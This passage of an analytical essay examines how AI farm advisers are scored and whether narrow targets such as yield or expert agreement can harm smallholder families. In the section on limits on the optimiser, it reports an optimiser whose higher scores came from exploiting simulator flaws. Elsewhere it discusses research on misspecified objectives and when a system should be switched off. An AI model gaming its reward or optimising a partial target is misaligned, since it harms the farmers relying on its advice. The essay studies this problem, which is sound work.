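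At the irrigated site, net profit rose by $1,066 per hectare, in dollars adjusted for local purchasing power. Of this, $228 came from lower environmental charges. Without those charges, the gain falls from 17% to 13%. Some of the charges may still matter to a farmer who wants to hand on good soil. Farmers would also have to spend about $186 more per hectare on inputs and labour, and the system doesn't check whether they have the money.

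The score includes labour only as one day's wage for each fertilizer application or irrigation. The charge is the same whether a worker spreads 20 kg or 200 kg, and whether the work falls in a quiet month or a busy one. The score leaves out the labour of harvesting the extra tonne of maize. Even so, the charge can help farmers. In 2023 the system used one irrigation, while the official package used six.

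The optimiser doesn't account for risk, unlike the CVaR methods that researchers have tested in simulation. It scores each plan on a single assumed course of the weather, so a plan that would fail in a drought can score as well as a safer one. Farmers might still be better protected than before, since Agri-SCHOLAR beat the official package in every simulated season, including the worst ones.

The comparison makes the system look better in two ways. First, the simulated farmer follows the official calendar rigidly, irrigating three times in the first four weeks of 2023 despite heavy rain. A real farmer would probably have skipped those irrigations. Second, the simulated crops do unusually well. The official package yields about 6.5 tonnes per hectare at the irrigated site, while an Indian government projection that Charan and colleagues cite for the 2023–24 season is 3.7 tonnes. No farmer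 has yet used the system, and the researchers plan to check the simulator against field trials.

### Limits on the optimiser

An optimiser can find plans that score well only because the simulator or the reward is wrong. Charan and colleagues tested whether the limits set by the language model prevent this. In one version they replaced these limits with ones that were the same every week, and in another they removed the upper limits. The table gives averages per hectare at the irrigated site.

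| Plan | Yield | Net profit | Inputs and labour | Environmental charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official package | 6,478 kg | $5,959 | $284 | $495 |
| Limits from the language model | 7,461 kg | $7,025 | $470 | $267 |
| Fixed limits | 7,615 kg | $7,200 | $401 | $321 |
| No upper limits | 7,083 kg | $1,683 | $4,451 | $1,234 |

Without upper limits, the optimiser applied 6,062 kg of nitrogen per hectare at planting in 2019, along with about six metres of water, and the season ended with a loss of $2,887. This plan probably did not exploit a fault in the reward, because the nitrogen alone cost over $3,900, more than half the value of the crop. The optimiser tried only about 90 plans at a time in the first week, so it may have searched badly once the range of possible plans became enormous.

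The version with fixed limits is more revealing because it scored higher than the full system. Charan and colleagues say its plans were not practical. One applied 2.8 kg of nitrogen per hectare, which is too little to spread evenly and not worth a day's work. Another put 190 kg on the field at planting, when seedlings can hardly use it. The simulator did not account for these problems, so the researchers dismiss the higher scores as exploitation of the model.

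That seems fair, but the same simulator also produced the 17% gain over the official package. The language model's limits can rule out absurd doses, but they can't correct a simulator that overestimates how much maize responds to nitrogen, so some of the 17% may come from such errors too.

### Does a price cure "economic blindness"?

Other systems recommend which crop to grow. Dwibedy, Nishtala and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Profit-Aware Crop Advisory System*, complain that most of these suffer from "economic blindness", because they pick the crop that suits the soil and ignore what it will sell for. Their own app, Kisan AI, scores each crop like this:

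score = 0.6 × suitability + 0.4 × price

The suitability and price scores both run from 0 to 1. In the researchers' example, rice scores 0.98 for suitability but only 0.15 for price, giving a combined score of 0.648. Maize scores 0.85 for suitability and 0.80 for price, giving 0.83, so the app recommends maize.

The crop with the higher price is not always the more profitable one, however. Suppose one crop sells for $1 a kilogram, yields 500 kg per hectare and costs $300 per hectare to grow, while another sells for $0.20, yields 4,000 kg and costs $400. The first makes a profit of $200 per hectare and the second $400. If both suit the soil equally well, Kisan AI would recommend the first because its price is higher. The formula also leaves out labour, the risk of a bad year, and whether the family could eat the crop.

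The price may not even have much influence. Kisan AI measures suitability with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that in effect vote on which of 22 crops fits the field. The shares add up to 1, so if rice gets 0.98, maize can't get more than 0.02. Maize's total score would then be at most 0.332, and the app would recommend rice despite its poor price. Once a crop has more than 83% of the vote, no price can change the recommendation.

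Dwibedy and colleagues report 99.3% accuracy, but this measures how often the model picks the crop listed in a dataset of 2,200 records. The dataset doesn't show whether anyone made money from that crop. The app does forecast prices up to six months ahead, which could help a farmer who already knows her yields and costs.

### Golden Facts

A chatbot's designers can't score its advice by simulating a season for every question, so they usually compare its answers with an expert's. Digital Green does this for FarmerChat, which had over 1 million users in five countries, according to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026).

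*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Digital Green processes questions from farmers in the Indian state of Bihar. The organisation groups similar questions and concentrates on the most common types. Four agricultural experts then rate draft answers from 1 to 5 on factual accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and relevance to the context, and correct them. The team breaks each corrected answer into "Golden Facts", short instructions that a farmer could follow, such as applying a first dose of 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice.

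About 12,000 expert answers yielded some 110,000 of these facts. Digital Green used them to train GPT-4o Mini, a language model, to list the facts relevant to a question. A second model turns the list into a friendly reply.

The main test is recall, the share of the expert's Golden Facts that appear in the model's answer. Training raised recall from 26.2% to 50.3% on 1,197 new questions. The average expert answer contains about nine facts, so the trained model gives four or five of them instead of two or three.

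Precision, the share of the model's facts that match the expert's, fell from 64.3% to 53.3%. The unmatched facts are not necessarily wrong, and Singh and colleagues argue that leaving out a dose or a safety warning is worse than adding a marginal fact. Four agronomists compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred the trained model's in 203 of 308 cases.

None of the five rating criteria is about cost or labour. An expert could consider both when judging relevance to context, and a separate conversation score includes whether the advice is feasible. But an answer can score very well on recall without addressing cost or labour.

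### When one dose counts as correct

Training a chatbot to give exact amounts makes sense because a farmer can't do much with advice to "apply fertilizer appropriately", and Digital Green's experts agreed on doses more than 90% of the time. But their agreement doesn't show that those doses are profitable for every farmer.

Singh and colleagues' test gives a chatbot no credit for telling a farmer to apply urea after transplanting if it leaves out the amount. The chatbot would also get no credit for the urea advice if it first asked the farmer how much she could spend.

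The instructions for finding contradictions treat amounts that don't overlap as a serious conflict. This is sensible for pesticides, where ten times the right dose could kill the crop. But if an expert recommends 100 kg of nitrogen for the invented field and the chatbot suggests 50 kg, the most profitable rate, the answer would count against the chatbot twice, once for missing a Golden Fact and once for contradicting the expert.

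The trained model did best on irrigation and worst on when to harvest. Singh and colleagues think this is because the right time to harvest depends on the weather, the variety and the market, which are hard to capture in fixed facts.

The Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP) ran into the same difficulty when it tried to write test questions with agronomists. AIEP, funded by the Gates Foundation and managed by the German development agency GIZ, supported five pilots of AI advisers in Kenya and Bihar. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was hard to write questions that were not trivial but had one right answer for everyone, partly because the answer depends on which inputs a farmer can find and afford.

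Many developers still look for one right fertiliser dose for each field. Gakhar, Bharti and Sahoo describe PaddyMitra, a WhatsApp chatbot that the International Rice Research Institute launched in the Indian state of Odisha in September 2025. The team used machine learning to find which factors matter most for the right dose of nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. Their examples all describe the field rather than the family farming it: soil type, rice variety, growth stage and climate zone.

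### Following the rules in Ghana

*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on the law. Pezego drafts pest advice for farmers in Ghana, and an extension officer checks new drafts before farmers see them. The researchers tested the system on 1,240 simulated cases, using two main scores.

The policy score is the share of answers that pass every safety rule, such as naming only registered chemicals and leaving enough time between spraying and harvest. Pezego scored 0.94, compared with 0.62 for the same language model on its own. The utility score measures how many of the required details an answer contains, including dosage, dilution and safety instructions. Pezego's utility score was 0.95.

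A second language model did the marking. In an earlier check on 135 reports, it caught 16 of the 19 drafts that officers had substantially corrected.

Neither score includes the cost of following the advice. The utility score might even be lower for a cheap option such as crushing armyworm eggs by hand, because that advice contains no dosage or dilution.

Pezego also saves time by reusing answers that officers have already approved. It reuses an answer when the crop, pest and growth stage match and the location and damage are similar enough, which happened in about 60% of simulated cases. Two farmers with the same pest could therefore get the same advice even if only one could afford to follow it.

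### What users say about chatbots

Once farmers are using a chatbot, its developers can measure what they think of it, commonly with the net promoter score. Users rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend the service, and the score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. The five AIEP pilots averaged about 60 in a survey of more than 800 farmers, compared with averages for digital farm services of 46 worldwide and 26 in Kenya.

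Farmers liked these services, but the survey had no comparison group and didn't measure how the advice affected their incomes. Half of those who had not applied the advice said they couldn't get or afford the inputs. Collis and colleagues take this as a sign that the advice doesn't always fit farmers' circumstances.

FarmerChat did similarly well, scoring 63 in Kenya. Digital Green also reports that 70% of farmers applied its recommendations within 30 days. That figure matches 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), a phone survey of 450 Kenyan users in July and August 2025. Of those surveyed, 51% had been to university, a polytechnic or similar, so they were not typical smallholders.

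To find out whether farmers had followed the chatbot's advice, the survey's interviewers reminded them of their recent questions and asked what they had done. The interviewers didn't know how the chatbot had answered. Analysts then compared the farmers' accounts with the advice. This makes it harder for farmers to exaggerate out of politeness, although they could still describe things they hadn't done.

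The two published accounts of this comparison differ. The full report says that 49% of farmers' actions overlapped completely or partly with the advice. 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* says that 66% of farmers took some action and that 80% of those actions matched the advice. The figures may be roughly compatible if the 49% is a share of all farmers interviewed, because 80% of 66% is 53%.

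Either way, about half of these users did something at least partly in line with what the chatbot suggested. But this figure measures whether users followed the advice, not whether they profited from it. One man told the interviewers he had learned that "I'm supposed to apply pesticide to crops". He may have saved his harvest or spent more on pesticide than the crop was worth.

In the survey, 78% of farmers said the chatbot had made their season much better. But the researchers did not survey farmers without the app, who might also have had a better season thanks to good rain or high prices.

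Rating a chatbot by farmers' satisfaction may also reward it for agreeing with them. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that in early tests of FarmerChat, farmers' trust rose significantly when the advice matched their own experience. This is reasonable, since experience often exposes bad advice. But the Indonesian seaweed farmers had learned nothing about pod size from experience, so they might have given a poor rating to the advice they most needed.

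Digital Green plans to let FarmerChat compare local fertilizer prices and arrange purchases. Price comparisons would give the chatbot some of the cost information that its Golden Facts lack, but arranging purchases could also create a reason to recommend buying fertilizer, as selling it does for dealers.

### Tests that include cost, labour and income

Some evaluations do consider whether farmers can follow the advice. The research institute IFPRI and Digital Green are testing the chatbot FarmerChat in India and Kenya from 2025 to 2027. They observe people using it and review whether its recommendations reflect what farmers can afford, which inputs they can buy locally, and how much labour they have. Rural 21 reports that farmers sometimes can't get the exact product the chatbot recommends. The partners have not yet published the official results.

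Such a review can find advice that a farmer couldn't follow, but researchers have to measure changes in her income to find advice that she could follow and would lose money on.

This has been practical on a large scale for older tools. CGIAR's *Improved uptake of RiceAdvice digital application for increasing farmers' yield and income* covers a programme in Mali that gave 95,749 farmers RiceAdvice recommendations, with 120 young service providers to help carry them out. The evaluation looked at income and food consumption as well as yield. Education, farm size and membership of a farmers' organisation influenced who used the advice, so simply comparing users with non-users could be misleading.

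A randomised trial avoids that problem. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes one for FarmerChat in Nakuru County, Kenya, covering about 3,000 households in 600 villages. The researchers randomly divided the villages into four groups of 150. They help farmers in the first group install the app and write questions. They show the second group a short video about a local farmer, meant to raise people's aspirations and encourage new ideas. The third group gets both, and the fourth gets neither.

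The main outcomes of the FarmerChat trial are farmers' use of extension, their knowledge and adoption of good practices, and their ability to make their own decisions. The last is unusual and comes close to the goal of independence. Income, consumption, food security and productivity are secondary outcomes. The trial could show that FarmerChat raises adoption, a common measure of success in extension, without raising farmers' incomes.

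The researchers had posted no results by early December 2026. Farmers in the trial have the app until the end of December, and the trial runs until March 2027. The Nigerian trial of a chatbot that explains risk has no published results either. Collis and colleagues wrote in January that partners in the AIEP pilots were still preparing to measure effects on yields and livelihoods. No published randomised trial appears to show whether a chatbot built on a language model raises smallholders' incomes.

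The Nakuru trial covers two seasons, and neither may be a very bad one. Its registered outcomes also don't include hours of work, so a family that earned more by working much longer could look like a clear success.

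## Whether a more capable adviser makes a wrong target worse

The models behind AI advisers are improving quickly. A newer chatbot should make fewer mistakes like the one that killed Mr Wu's sesame. But it may also be better at raising a score that leaves out much of what a family wants. The worry runs like this:

1. An AI adviser looks for the advice that scores best on a measured target, such as yield.
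2. The target leaves out some things the farmer values, such as cash, safety and free time.
3. Beyond some point, she can raise the score further only by giving up some of those things.
4. A more capable adviser gets her further past that point, and a more persuasive one takes more farmers there.
5. Farmers can't reliably spot and reject the advice that harms them.

If all five claims are true, improving the model without changing its target will eventually leave farmers worse off. The first two are largely true of current systems, because designers score them on measures like simulated profit or agreement with experts, and no such measure covers everything a household wants. The other three are harder to establish.

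### Rewarding part of a job

Economists have studied a similar problem with human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Some teachers also cheat. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her geography classes answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

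In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides her attention between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. A bonus for the measured task draws her attention away from the other. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus.

This result depends on the two tasks competing for attention. If doing one makes the other easier, a bonus can help both. It also depends on people being willing to do some work without a bonus, because otherwise a fixed wage would achieve nothing.

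Software doesn't fit these assumptions exactly. Calculating a fertilizer rate doesn't make a computer less able to check the price of maize, but following the advice uses up the farmer's limited land, money and working days. An optimiser also has no equivalent of a fixed wage, since without a score it has no basis for choosing one plan over another. A language model depends less on a score, because its training text includes plenty about costs and failed harvests.

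### Optimising part of what a person values

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies the idea to machines. Its example is a website whose designer values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety of content, and the community's well-being. The total benefit is the sum of four numbers, one for each of these. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100.

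The designer tells the system to raise only revenue and engagement. Total benefit rises at first, levels off, and then falls as the system takes resources away from variety and well-being. The same eventually happens with any other pair of targets.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that if a machine keeps optimising a fixed, incomplete target, the person's total benefit can fall below any level, whatever method the machine uses. They assume that the person always wants more of each thing, that increasing any one of them eventually becomes either impossible or not worth the resulting losses in the others, and that at least one of the things omitted from the target can fall very far.

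Suppose a farm family has 100 days to use in a season. If it spends h days on maize, the maize is worth 100√h dollars. The other days go to vegetables, paid work and rest, which are worth 100√(100 − h) dollars to the family.

| Days on maize | Value of maize | Value of everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $400 | $917 | $1,317 |
| 36 | $600 | $800 | $1,400 |
| 50 | $707 | $707 | $1,414 |
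| 84 | $917 | $400 | $1,317 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

The family starts out spending 16 days on maize. If an adviser that scores only maize persuades them to spend 36 days on it, they end up $83 better off. If it persuades them to spend 84 days, the value of their maize more than doubles, but they are no better off than when they started. At 100 days, they are $317 worse off.

This assumes that a more capable adviser pushes further in the same direction, but it might instead teach the family to grow more maize with the same work. If better methods raised the value of the maize by half, 100 days of work would produce $1,500 of maize. The family would be $183 better off than with no advice, but still about $300 worse off than if it had divided its time well. So a more capable adviser with the wrong target can help a family, even though the family misses much of the possible gain.

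The size of the harm also depends on how much worse the things left out of the target can get. A family's days of rest can't drop below zero, but its debts can keep growing.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person gains if the machine leaves everything the target omits unchanged. She can also gain by revising the target regularly, provided the machine works slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. If it might waste them without limit, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Regular revision is difficult on a farm, where a family may see the results of a plan only once or twice a year.

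A small error in the target can matter a great deal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that must pass through an intermediate stage to reach its goal. If the designers attach even a small reward to that stage, the highest-scoring policy can be to stay there and never reach the goal. Yield is a means to what a farming family wants, so the example is relevant, but a hypothetical case can't show how often this happens on farms.

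### How far yield and welfare rise together

Many smallholders may be able to raise their yields a lot before yield conflicts with their other goals. Zambian maize growers, for example, harvest only a fraction of the yield that was most profitable in simulations. An adviser that helped them get higher yields from their existing inputs would probably raise their profit too, unless the extra work cost them too much.

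The crop also limits how much nitrogen a yield-maximising adviser will recommend. Once extra nitrogen adds no grain, even a very capable adviser has no reason to recommend more. And farmers can exceed the profitable rate without a capable adviser, as the Kenyan ministry's fertilizer package showed.

A better adviser can reduce the harm from a wrong target. On the invented field where the soil already supplied some nitrogen, yield-maximising advice cost the farmer at least $90 less with a soil test, because the adviser no longer told the farmer to buy fertilizer that the crop couldn't use.

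University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026) provides some evidence from real fields. In a Nebraska farm contest, researchers used ChatGPT-4o to manage a plot alongside experienced farmers. The plot's yield was in the top third and significantly above the average farmer's, but the plot did less well on profit and input efficiency. It used irrigation water less efficiently than average, and the model sometimes lacked information such as irrigation costs.

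This fits the idea that an adviser neglects what its data leave out. But the researchers, not the AI, decided how to sell the grain, and their simple choices limited the plot's profit. We therefore can't attribute the weaker financial result to the AI's pursuit of yield.

### Costs that nobody asked about

A language model might make up for a narrow target by mentioning costs and risks without being asked. Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, tested the language model Claude Sonnet 4 with data from 28 rice fields in Fukushima, Japan. The data covered soil, weather and farming methods, but not costs or prices. They gave the model a chart of the factors that predicted higher yields and asked for recommendations for farmers. It then wrote code for further analyses and revised its advice ten times.

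The model's advice did address money, starting with returns on investment in the fourth revision. By the tenth, it included warnings about risks and suggestions for when to give up on a plan. Twelve crop scientists scored each version from 1 to 7 on several criteria, and their scores for attention to cost rose until the seventh and eighth revisions. But the model had no economic data, so its reasoning about costs was not based on the farm's finances, though a farmer could easily have mistaken it for a real calculation.

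The extra revisions eventually made the advice worse. The scientists' average rating of it across all the criteria rose from 3.68 for the first version to 4.91 for the third revision, then fell to 2.64 by the tenth, when the advice had become long and abstract.

Fourteen language models scored the same versions. They also preferred the early revisions, but rated the last version above the first, by 5.18 to 4.78. A developer who used those scores to choose between the two would have picked the last version, which the scientists thought was worse.

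Developers can also tell a model to consider costs. *AgriManager* (2026), a set of simulated tests for language models, includes a potato-growing task with instructions to maximise "profit, not raw yield". In one sample, the model reasoned that earlier doses of nitrogen and phosphorus had raised costs without clearly improving the yield, then chose to add 40 kg of potassium per hectare. So the instruction affected how the model reasoned, but this doesn't prove that the potassium would pay for itself. Another task in the set has no production costs, so a model could do well on it without learning to weigh them.

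These examples weaken the argument a little. A language model is less likely than a simple optimiser to ignore money entirely. But to give a family useful advice about money, it still needs information about what they pay for inputs and what they can afford to lose.

### Ignoring the advice

Farmers have long protected themselves from bad advice by not following it, as many did under Training and Visit in Kenya and after visiting plant clinics in Zambia.

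Some bad advice is easy to reject, and farmers won't lose money on a recommendation they can't carry out. CGIAR reports that when researchers in Nigeria asked language models how cassava farmers should control weeds, some answers were too generic and others were impractical for small farms.

But ignoring advice protects farmers only if they reject harmful advice more often than helpful advice. The World Bank attributes low use of digital services to poor digital and language skills, cost, irrelevant content and a lack of trust. Low use doesn't show that farmers are screening out harmful advice, since those who can't read the messages miss helpful advice too.

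A trial of AI business advice in Kenya shows that some people can filter advice better than others. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small business owners in 2023, including some poultry farmers. Half, chosen at random, could use a WhatsApp assistant built on GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions. The others received a business training guide, which only one person mentioned when describing changes to their business.

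The assistant made no clear difference to revenue and profit on average. But the researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses had done better before the trial with those whose businesses had done worse. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made the weaker half do nearly 10% worse, while the stronger half may have done over 15% better.

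Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, with an average of nearly two dozen suggestions per person. Weaker owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions to cut prices or spend more on advertising. Stronger owners tended to find changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a popular new detergent for a car wash.

Otis and colleagues conclude that the stronger owners were better at judging the advice. That is plausible, but this part of the analysis was exploratory, and money may also have mattered. A struggling business can cut its prices but may not be able to afford a new source of power.

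The trial shows that the freedom to reject advice doesn't protect everyone, but it doesn't test the whole argument because the assistant wasn't maximising a narrow measure like yield.

A better model might help weaker owners by giving them fewer generic suggestions. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), the researchers suggest giving the assistant more information about each business so that it can leave out advice that doesn't fit. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School there is some evidence that human coaches can also help. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a newer trial in Kampala, where half the entrepreneurs can use a language model in place of a mentor.

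### Trust, loans and machines

Farmers may reject advice less often as AI advisers improve. Some FarmerChat users are sceptical at first, but Rural 21 reports that repeated good experiences build their trust. That trust is reasonable for advice they can check. A farmer can see whether a treatment has killed the caterpillars, but it is much harder to tell whether a season's plan has raised her income. An adviser that is usually right about caterpillars may therefore win her trust on questions where it has the wrong target.

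Developers have good reason to seek farmers' trust. CGIAR points out that most tests of language models focus on accuracy, although trust and ease of use determine whether farmers use a service. But if a chatbot becomes more trusted and easier to use, more farmers will also follow any advice it gives that doesn't serve their goals.

A human expert may not be enough to offset a chatbot's influence. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long randomised trial in which giving patients access to a chatbot shifted the decisions they and their doctors reached towards the chatbot's advice. Those shifts may have improved the decisions, and medicine differs from farming. Still, an extension officer might find it hard to change the mind of a farmer who already has a clear and confident plan from a chatbot.

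Loans can also make advice harder to refuse. Crop2Cash, the Nigerian platform, arranges for banks and other funders to buy fertilizer, chemicals and seed from suppliers, so farmers receive these inputs instead of cash. In *Take-up of Cash Loans vs. Agricultural Input Loans*, Ambler, Balana and colleagues (2024) offered some Crop2Cash borrowers an extra 10% on their loans. About 60% accepted when the extra came as inputs, and 40% when it came as cash.

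Farmers could still decline the extra inputs. Of the 22 who told the researchers they had done so, about half said they didn't use such inputs. But everyone had already taken the main loan, so the pilot can't show how many would refuse unsuitable inputs if refusing meant losing the loan. Farmers also spent nearly three times as much on labour as on fertilizer, and they can't pay workers with a loan of inputs.

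In the pilot, only one of the 286 farmers had repaid in full by the end of the loan period, and about a third had repaid nothing. Crop2Cash says 80% to 90% repay in full in a normal season. Ambler and colleagues blame inflation and a tripling of petrol prices rather than the extra loans. An adviser that judged the season by yield would miss the unpaid debts.

Some companies combine advice with other services. *Information Fusion in Smart Agriculture* (2024) describes Jiva, which offered free AI advice and cash advances for inputs, and helped farmers buy inputs and sell crops. A farmer who relied on one company for all of this might hesitate to ignore its advice, even if the company did not require farmers to follow it. An insurer could go further by refusing to pay for a failed crop unless the farmer had followed the recommended plan. That might discourage careless farming, but it could also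 deny a payout to a farmer who had spent less than the plan required.

Machinery can take away the farmer's chance to refuse each step. Without upper limits, Charan and colleagues' optimiser produced a plan for over six tonnes of nitrogen per hectare. Any farmer would reject that plan, and a simple cap would stop a machine from carrying it out, but either safeguard could miss an extra 20 kg. In Nebraska, the researchers sometimes adjusted the AI's recommendations when they had information it lacked. A spreader that follows a digital map leaves less opportunity for such adjustments, unless somebody checks the map first.

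### When the argument holds

A better model will probably help a farmer who has low yields, spends little on inputs and uses a chatbot mainly to identify diseases. She can gain a lot of maize before she has to give up much else, and she can ignore the advice if it costs too much. A better model may help her even if the chatbot's makers judge it only by yield.

The danger is greater when a farm is already near its highest yield, or when the extra harvest depends on borrowed money or unpaid family work. It also grows if a new model improves mainly at persuading farmers to spend or work more, and a lender or machine makes the advice hard to refuse. A family without savings could then lose a lot in one bad season, before anyone has corrected the target.

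Trials can miss this kind of harm. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* describes a trial of FarmerChat in 317 villages from June 2026 to December 2027. The main outcomes include farmers' confidence in their decisions, adoption of improved practices, and productivity. Food security is a secondary outcome, but profit and debt are on neither list. A more direct test of the argument would be to give some villages an older model and others a newer one, with the same instructions, and compare families' earnings, debts and working hours.

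## Ways to give an AI adviser the farmer's goals

Even an AI adviser that could predict every harvest and price exactly would still need information about what the family wants. Suppose a farmer has one hectare of maize and four ways to grow it next season. Seven years in ten are good and three are bad. Grain is worth $0.20 a kilogram, and a day of the family's work is worth $3.

| Option | Good year | Bad year | Added cost | Extra work |
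|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Present practice | 1,800 kg | 1,000 kg | $0 | 0 days |
| B. Half-rate fertilizer | 2,700 kg | 1,150 kg | $60 | 0 days |
| C. Full-rate fertilizer | 3,600 kg | 1,200 kg | $200 | 0 days |
| D. Labour-intensive planting | 3,000 kg | 1,700 kg | $10 | 45 days |

In the next table, the return is the value of the harvest minus the added cost. The last two columns also subtract $3 for each extra day of work.

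| Option | Average yield | Average return before labour | Average return after labour | Bad-year return after labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,560 kg | $312 | $312 | **$200** |
| B | 2,235 kg | $387 | **$387** | $170 |
| C | **2,880 kg** | $376 | $376 | $40 |
| D | 2,610 kg | **$512** | $377 | $195 |

Each column has a different winner. An adviser that scored only yield would recommend C, which leaves the family with $160 less in a bad year than changing nothing. Some of the other margins are very small. If a day's work were worth $2.75 instead of $3, D would win the last two columns.

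### Adding the goals together

The simplest way to combine goals is to give each one a weight and add up the results. For a family that cares about its average income and its bad years, the score could be:

(1 − k) × average return + k × bad-year return

Both returns are after labour. If k is 0, bad years get no extra weight, and if k is 1, only bad years count. On the invented farm, B is best when k is below about 0.29, D is best between about 0.29 and 0.93, and A is best above that. C is never best. The adviser therefore needs only a rough idea of k. This helps because hardly any farmer could say whether hers was 0.4 or 0.6.

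One drawback of adding is that a high enough average can make up for any disaster. With k at 0.5, C would score highest if its average return rose to $540, even if a bad year left the family with only $40. Adding can also rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose one plan returns $400 on average and nothing in a bad year, another returns $200 every year, and a third returns $290 on average and $90 in a bad year. Many families might prefer the third, but no value of k gives it the highest score.

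Designers also tend to fix the weight given to each goal before they train the software. A conventional neural network then keeps optimising for the same objective, whatever a particular farmer wants. *AgriManager* instead tests a language model that is given the objective in its instructions at every step. A small model trained only on yield, which reasoned in writing before each decision, could also optimise for objectives it had not been trained on. This would make it much easier to give each farmer her own objective, but somebody still has to write it. The results also come from simulations, and training on one crop simulator mostly made the models worse at managing crops in another.

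Pannell, Malcolm and Kingwell (2000), in *Are we risking too much?*, question whether a model that advises farmers needs a weight for caution. They compared plans by their certainty equivalent, the sure income a farmer would value as much as the plan's risky income. In a model of farms in north-west Syria, where the weather is very unreliable, even a highly cautious farmer lost less than 2% by this measure when following the plan with the highest average profit. In a Western Australian model, ignoring the farmer's caution cost about $450 a year, while ignoring her ability to change plans during the season cost nearly $12,000. Returns differ little among plans close to the most profitable one, so a cautious plan and a bolder one are often worth almost the same.

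The invented farm fits this argument quite well. B, the best option on average after labour, earns only $30 less than A in a bad year, so most of the benefit comes from replacing yield with a proper measure of return. But Pannell and colleagues accept that caution may matter more for large, all-or-nothing decisions such as buying land. For a family without savings, borrowing $200 for fertilizer could be that kind of decision.

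### Limits on cash and labour

A hard limit rules out plans that the family couldn't carry out or couldn't live with. The adviser looks for the highest average return among the options that meet three conditions:

- The added cost is no more than the family's spare cash.
- The extra work is no more than its spare days.
- The harvest in a bad year is at least as much as it needs to eat.

A family with $100 and 20 spare days can't choose C or D, so the adviser recommends B. If the family has only $30, only A remains. If it needs 1,500 kg of maize a year, only D is safe enough, and if it also has just 20 spare days, no option meets the conditions. The family would need to know that, because it might have to look for paid work or arrange to buy food.

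A hard spending limit rules out any plan that costs more, however profitable, which is what a family needs if it really has no more money. But it also rules out plans that cost only slightly too much. A family with $59 would get A, although B costs only a dollar more than the family has and returns $75 more than A on average. A better adviser would point this out, or suggest fertilizing part of the field. Using the half rate on half the hectare costs $30 and raises the average return from $312 to about $350.

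A limit on the farmer's spending would be fairly easy to add to some existing systems. Charan and colleagues, for example, already limit the doses and irrigation that their optimiser can consider. A spending limit would prevent some advice that farmers can't afford to follow, but it wouldn't give them more money. Collis and colleagues found that many farmers couldn't get or afford the inputs their chatbots recommended, and concluded that advice will have to be combined with services that ease those constraints.

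### Asking a few questions

The adviser needs information about these limits to apply them. Collis and colleagues describe an imaginary call from a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who asks when to plant. The system looks up a weather forecast and planting advice before it replies. Such systems can also look up soil maps and sometimes market prices, but no database shows how much cash the farmer has or who will do the weeding.

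Four questions would cover most of what the adviser needs on the invented farm:

1. How much could you spend before harvest without borrowing?
2. How many extra days could your family work in the month after planting, and who would work them?
3. What would those people do or earn otherwise?
4. How much maize do you need to harvest to get through the year?

Questions about spare cash and savings are easier to answer than a question about attitudes to risk, and a wrong answer is easier to correct. But a family's spare cash can disappear in a week if a child falls ill. A farmer may understate her savings if she thinks the service is connected to a subsidy, or overstate them if she hopes for a loan.

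Each question takes effort, especially over the phone, so an adviser can't ask about everything. Some designers try to avoid questions by using people's past actions to infer what they want.

### Learning goals from past choices

Inverse reinforcement learning turns ordinary reinforcement learning around. It starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. The usual method assumes that people tend to choose better options but sometimes slip:

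chance of choosing a = exp(β × G(a)) / (the sum of exp(β × G) over all available options)

Here G(a) is how well option a serves the person's goals, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. The software tries different versions of G and gives more weight to those under which her actual choices would be likely.

Suppose the farmer chose A last year. The adviser initially gives equal probability to her caring about her average return and her caring about her bad-year return, both after labour. It also assumes that each extra $20 makes her about 2.7 times as likely to pick an option. She would have had only a 1% chance of choosing A if she cared about the average, compared with 50% if she cared about bad years. That single choice raises the adviser's probability that she puts bad years first to 98%.

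But perhaps she had no cash at planting time, so A was her only option. She would have chosen it whatever her goals were, so the adviser can't infer them from her choice. Without this information, the adviser may keep recommending A after she has saved $60, when B would earn her $75 more on average.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study this kind of mistake. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed a cheaper one with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

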